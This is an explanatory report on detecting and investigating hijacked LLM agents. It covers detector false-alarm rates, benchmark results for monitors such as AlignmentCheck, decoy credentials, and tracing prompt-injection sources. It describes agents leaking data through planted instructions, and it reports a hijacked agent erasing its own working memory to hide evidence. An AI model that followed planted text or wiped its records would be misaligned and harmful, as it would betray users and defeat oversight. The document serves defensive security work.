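Attacks are probably rare compared with ordinary use, so even an accurate detector may raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000,000 agent sessions and attackers hijack 20 of them. A detector that catches 95% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would catch 19 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has published the true share of hijacked sessions.

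The detector raises 0.95 × 20 = 19 true alerts and 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,000 false ones, so about one alert in 527 is real. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst would need around 1,670 hours to check them all, which is most of a working year. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless session in 53,000.

In general, if *p* is the share of sessions that attackers hijack, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

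*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the false alarm rate *f* matters far more than the detection rate *d*. Raising *d* from 95% to 100% would add one true alert to the 19, while halving *f* would remove 5,000 false alerts.

A second signal can greatly reduce false alerts. Suppose it detects 80% of hijacked sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, and the company investigates only sessions that both signals flag. If the signals are independent, about 15 true alerts and 10 false ones remain.

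| Sessions flagged | Hijacked | Harmless | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first signal | 19 | About 10,000 | 0.19% |
| By both, if independent | About 15 | About 10 | 60% |
| By both, in the worst case | 15 or 16 | About 1,000 | About 1.5% |

In the worst case, the first signal also flags every harmless session that the second flags, so it removes none of the second signal's 1,000 false alarms. Dependence between the signals can multiply the false alerts by a hundred, though the number of attacks caught stays at 15 or 16.

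The signals are unlikely to be fully independent. A developer who asks an agent to read a bug report, log in to a server and publish a fix will trigger many of them at once, because the job resembles an attack. A company can get closer to independence by choosing signals from different sources, such as the agent's tool calls and the network's record of new destinations. It should then count how often the two go off together in sessions it knows are harmless.

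In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers still lacked a clear idea of how low a false alarm rate has to be.

### Published tests of session monitoring

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) measured the problem for agents in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*. They reviewed eleven earlier evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. None of the evaluations had varied that share to see what would happen when attacks were rare.

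They then tested several detectors on finished sessions from two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions in email, banking, web, coding and medical work. AgentDojo provided recorded runs of five commercial models. One simple statistical detector used the agent's choice of tools and features such as session length. A sequence model also used the order of the calls. The third detector, AlignmentCheck from Meta's LlamaFirewall, uses a language model to judge whether an action serves a goal that the user did not set.

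The table shows the results and what they would mean if attackers had hijacked 2% of sessions, a thousand times the rate in the illustration above.

| Detector and benchmark | Hijacked sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Alerts that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector, AgentDrift | 77% | 19% | 8% |
| Sequence model, AgentDrift | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDrift | 85% | 22% | 7% |
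| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3, AgentDojo | 90% | 17% | 10% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDrift | 87% | 31% | 5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5, AgentDojo | 88% | 3.8% | 32% |

Given one hijacked and one harmless session, the statistical detector scored the hijacked one higher about 88% of the time, a respectable result by a common measure. Yet at a 2% attack rate, it would raise about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1%, only one alert in 250 would be real. Gao (2026) similarly concluded in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that monitors that examine a model's internal activity may rank cases well and still be unusable at a false alarm rate the company can tolerate.

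The share of alerts that are real attacks also depends on the kind of harmless session. The statistical detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those designed to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, 11.7% of alerts would be real if all harmless sessions were ordinary, and 3.9% if all were look-alikes. False alarms cluster in the look-alikes, which is also a reason to doubt that two signals will be independent.

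Detectors that performed well on one benchmark often failed on the other. A text-based detector was nearly perfect on AgentDrift but did about as well as guessing on AgentDojo, apparently because it had learned the writing style of the synthetic sessions. The trained detectors that relied on tool names also got worse when the agent used unfamiliar tools. AlignmentCheck transferred much better, although Meta had previously tested it on AgentDojo and may have adjusted it to suit that benchmark.

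Text classifiers vary just as widely. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that they wrongly flagged between 0% and over 90% of harmless tool results. One flagged 1.2% of ordinary emails but 67% of the results in a customer service benchmark, so a company needs to measure false alarms on the text its own agents receive.

AgentDrift's sessions are synthetic, the AgentDojo sample had only 392 harmless sessions, and Abbasi and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the detector. The study also scored sessions after they had ended, so a correct alert would start an investigation but would come too late to prevent the theft.

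### Decoy credentials

A company can also plant a false password or access token that no legitimate program needs, and have the system raise an alert if someone tries to use it. *PHANTOM* (2026) traces the idea through earlier research on "honeytokens", which include fake accounts, files and database records, and "honeywords", decoy passwords that reveal when a thief has cracked a stolen password file. A decoy can have a very low false alarm rate if only attackers have a reason to use it, but agents make that assumption less safe.

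In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys against AI agents trying to take records from a mock server. A page on the server exposed a real access key. In two exploratory sessions, an agent went straight to that key and ignored the decoys placed elsewhere.

In the main experiment, Ghifiardi ran 20 sessions under each of three conditions.

| What the exposed page contained | Sessions in which the agent took the records | Sessions in which the system blocked the agent |
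|---|---|---|
| The real key | 20 | 0 |
| Nothing, because the page was removed | 0 | 0 |
| A decoy key | 0 | 19 |

Removing the real key prevented the theft. The decoy prevented no additional theft, but it added a clear alert that identified the client responsible. In a separate test on Google Cloud, a decoy login service triggered a block in about 0.3 seconds, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests.

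A harmless agent also found the decoy key, used it instead of the correct key in its instructions, and lost access. Ghifiardi therefore recommends treating the use of a decoy as strong but not conclusive evidence of an attack, and responding with a limited, reversible block. The experiment blocked the client that had used the decoy for 15 minutes.

The results come from small models and one artificial server. With no thefts in 20 sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence. The agents were also openly attacking a server, unlike a mail assistant that follows a planted instruction. A decoy among a developer's credentials could reveal a hijacked coding agent in the same way, but only after somebody tried to use the decoy.

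Another method places decoys in the model's context. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a design in which the software keeps the real credentials for tool calls and the model sees only false ones. If a false credential appears in an answer, the model has disclosed something from its context. The method does not cover secrets sent in the arguments of a tool call, which is how many of the attacks on agents moved data.

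### First steps after an alert

To stop the agent, the response team should pause its session, cut off its network access and turn off any scheduled runs. Pausing is better than closing the program, because closing it may erase unsaved context. The team also needs to look for other programs the agent started, since these may keep running.

The team should revoke every token the agent could have used or read, then check that the old ones no longer work. Cline's leftover token shows why that check matters, although the AI Incident Database records that Cline found no evidence that the incident exposed user data. If the alert is uncertain, briefly blocking one client causes less disruption than replacing every credential in the company. If there is evidence of theft, a temporary block is not enough, because the attacker may still have a copy of the token.

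Investigators need the user's request, everything the agent read, its tool calls and results, any recorded reasoning, and the approvals. They should also save the original email, web page or issue, because its author may change or delete it. They should store the copies where the agent's account cannot alter them. In an example from Yao and colleagues, a hijacked agent's last action was to clear its own working memory.

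**Trace the source text.** The investigation then works backwards from the suspicious action. AgentTracer, the system built by Yao and colleagues, automates this in four stages:

1. It finds the suspicious action in the logs and the user request that came before it.
2. It uses the agent's recorded reasoning to work out which earlier result led to each later action.
3. It marks the actions that the request does not justify.
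4. It follows the marked actions back to their origin. If that is an outside text, it reports the text as the source of the attack.

The researchers tested it on 600 successful attacks, mixed into logs with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 harmless tool calls. In 94% of cases it identified exactly where the hostile text entered, and it recovered about 90% of the attacker's steps. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, it found 94 of the entry points, while Codex found 70 when asked to investigate the logs directly.

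The researchers supplied the suspicious action at the start of each investigation, so these results do not show that AgentTracer could discover an attack on its own. It also relies on the agent's reasoning. The share of entry points it found fell from 91% to 74% when the researchers linked actions only by their order in time.

Once investigators know the source, they can search other mailboxes, repositories and sessions for the same text. They also need to remove that text from any saved memory or settings, or the attack may recur in the next session.

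### What the records cannot show

When an attack runs on a provider's servers, the decisive records may exist only there. Even complete tool-call logs may show that the agent ran a script but not which files the script opened, unless the company also records system activity. AgentTracer excludes attacks that lead to no tool call, such as planted text that only distorts an answer.

The suspicious sequence also depends on a mismatch between the agent's actions and the user's request. There is no mismatch when a user asks an agent to pay a bill that an attacker has falsified, as in Randori's tests. It is also hard to recognise when an agent leaks data through its choice between permitted pages, as in ZombieAgent, because each page visit may seem reasonable.

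Other evidence lies outside the company's accounts. According to Heaton, Glow found that 93% of the screenshot cases involved repositories under employees' personal usernames. A search of the company's own GitHub organisation would have missed them. Tools that scan code for passwords only read text, so they would also have missed secrets in the screenshots.

An empty log is weak evidence that no attack happened. Before relying on it, an investigator has to check whether logging was on, which actions it covered and how long the company kept the records. Turning on full logging afterwards will not recover the agent's context if nobody saved it at the time.
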